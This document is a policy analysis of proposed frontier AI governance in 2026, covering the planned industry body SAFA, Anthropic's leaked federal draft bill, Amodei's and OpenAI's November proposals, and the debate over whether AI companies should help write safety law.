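Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarizes reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are undecided.

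A shared standard could reduce the pressure to launch M before a rival's model comes out in July. If both companies had to pass the same test, neither would lose customers by waiting for the result. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) lists this as one purpose of the talks. But a shared standard only works if the important rivals join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

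The reports do not make clear who would govern SAFA. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be its chief executive, and considered Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. Either would bring experience from outside the three companies. But the board that appoints the chief executive and approves the standards matters more. If the three companies filled the board with their own executives, M's chief executive could be barred from her own company's safety committee and still vote on the standard that committee had to apply.

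The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA lets people from the industry vote on rules, but it limits their power in ways that SAFA might not:

- Its bylaws require more public members than industry members on its board.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rule changes and can review its disciplinary decisions.
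- Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to it, so they can't escape a strict rule by leaving.

Austin argues that self-regulation works at FINRA only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA would have no such overseer. According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called in July for a standards body backed by the US government. The lack of an overseer is therefore not good evidence that the companies wanted to avoid one. But without one, nobody could overrule SAFA if its members agreed on a weak standard.

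### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. The most detailed criticism comes from Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. By his account, the government could stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent, explain how the catastrophe would happen, and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe no deference to the regulator, and an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

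Suppose the government wanted to stop work on M on June 1. A four percent failure rate in M's filters might not count as an imminent catastrophe. Even if the government won, the order would lapse in mid-July. Because this public power is so hard to use, the main check on M would again be whoever makes the decisions inside the company.

The draft would also have prevented states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, hire independent evaluators or report incidents. Wiblin concludes that this would have undone most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft seems to conflict with the framework Anthropic published in June, under which federal law would override state law only if the federal law was at least as strict. A clause about the states' power to halt dangerous models was not connected to the rest of the draft, so its effect was unclear.

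Wiblin acknowledges a reason for making federal power hard to use. Some officials in the Trump administration have been very hostile to Anthropic, and they could use a broad power to demand political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. He would prefer to leave the power to halt models with states such as California for now. If Congress still wants federal law to override state law, he suggests letting state attorneys general ask the court for an order too, so that getting one would not depend on a single official. Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on state law, but Wiblin had seen no sign that it would let states halt a model.

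### The November proposals and earlier calls for law

Amodei proposed broader public powers in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. Congress would require companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. Government agencies or organizations they license would test models, and the government could block a dangerous one. He also wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to set safety conditions that models must meet at certain levels of capability. A regulator would choose those levels, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

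Another of his principles would limit how fast AI can improve AI by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. If M came out of training in March, its developer could not use it for that work until May or June. The wait would give a safety committee more time to review the test results, regardless of what M's chief executive had promised.

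Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This is a clear improvement on the leaked draft, at least as Wiblin describes it. None of the essay's five principles covers who should sit on a company's safety committee.

*People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News.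 A standards body would have to set one method, or a developer could choose the calculation that kept its model below the threshold.

OpenAI's main argument, quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, is that shared standards keep cautious companies from falling behind competitors. OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

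OpenAI had been more specific in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the requests included common testing methods, monitoring for misaligned models, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also promised support for state laws until Congress acted. So the gap in the November essay does not mean that OpenAI opposes binding law.

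The companies' plans differ most in who could stop a model:

| Proposal | Who would judge the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | A federal testing center | The center could not block deployment |
| SAFA, as reported in September | Perhaps SAFA itself, or auditors it certifies | Not decided |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, as Wiblin describes it | The Commerce Secretary and a federal judge | The judge, for 45 days at a time |
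| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Agencies or licensed organizations | The government |
| OpenAI's essay, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

### Whether AI companies should help write the law

Dave Karpf opposes letting the AI industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company could support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, similarly accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

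According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. This is a good defense of Amodei's essays, which anyone can criticize, but a weaker one of the draft bill, which Anthropic circulated privately until it leaked. Some critics also think the public proposals are too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

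The best argument for involving the companies is that they know the most about how to test their models. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center, has enough expertise or money to test them.

But a company can provide that knowledge without controlling the decision. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening CAISI, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the company can launch anyway. So if an understaffed CAISI needed ten weeks to test M, its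 evaluation could have no effect on a launch after eight. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five leading developers.

The deadline is a sensible protection against a slow agency, but it rewards companies for keeping the agency weak. Congress could give CAISI a fixed budget from developer fees, so that companies pay for its expertise without controlling it. Congress could also let CAISI extend the deadline when a company delivers its files late.

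Outsiders can also write the first draft of safety rules. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences on British and American relations, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed them by early December 2026. But a foundation can write general principles about responsible development much more easily than it can decide whether a model that needed three hints has crossed a hacking threshold.
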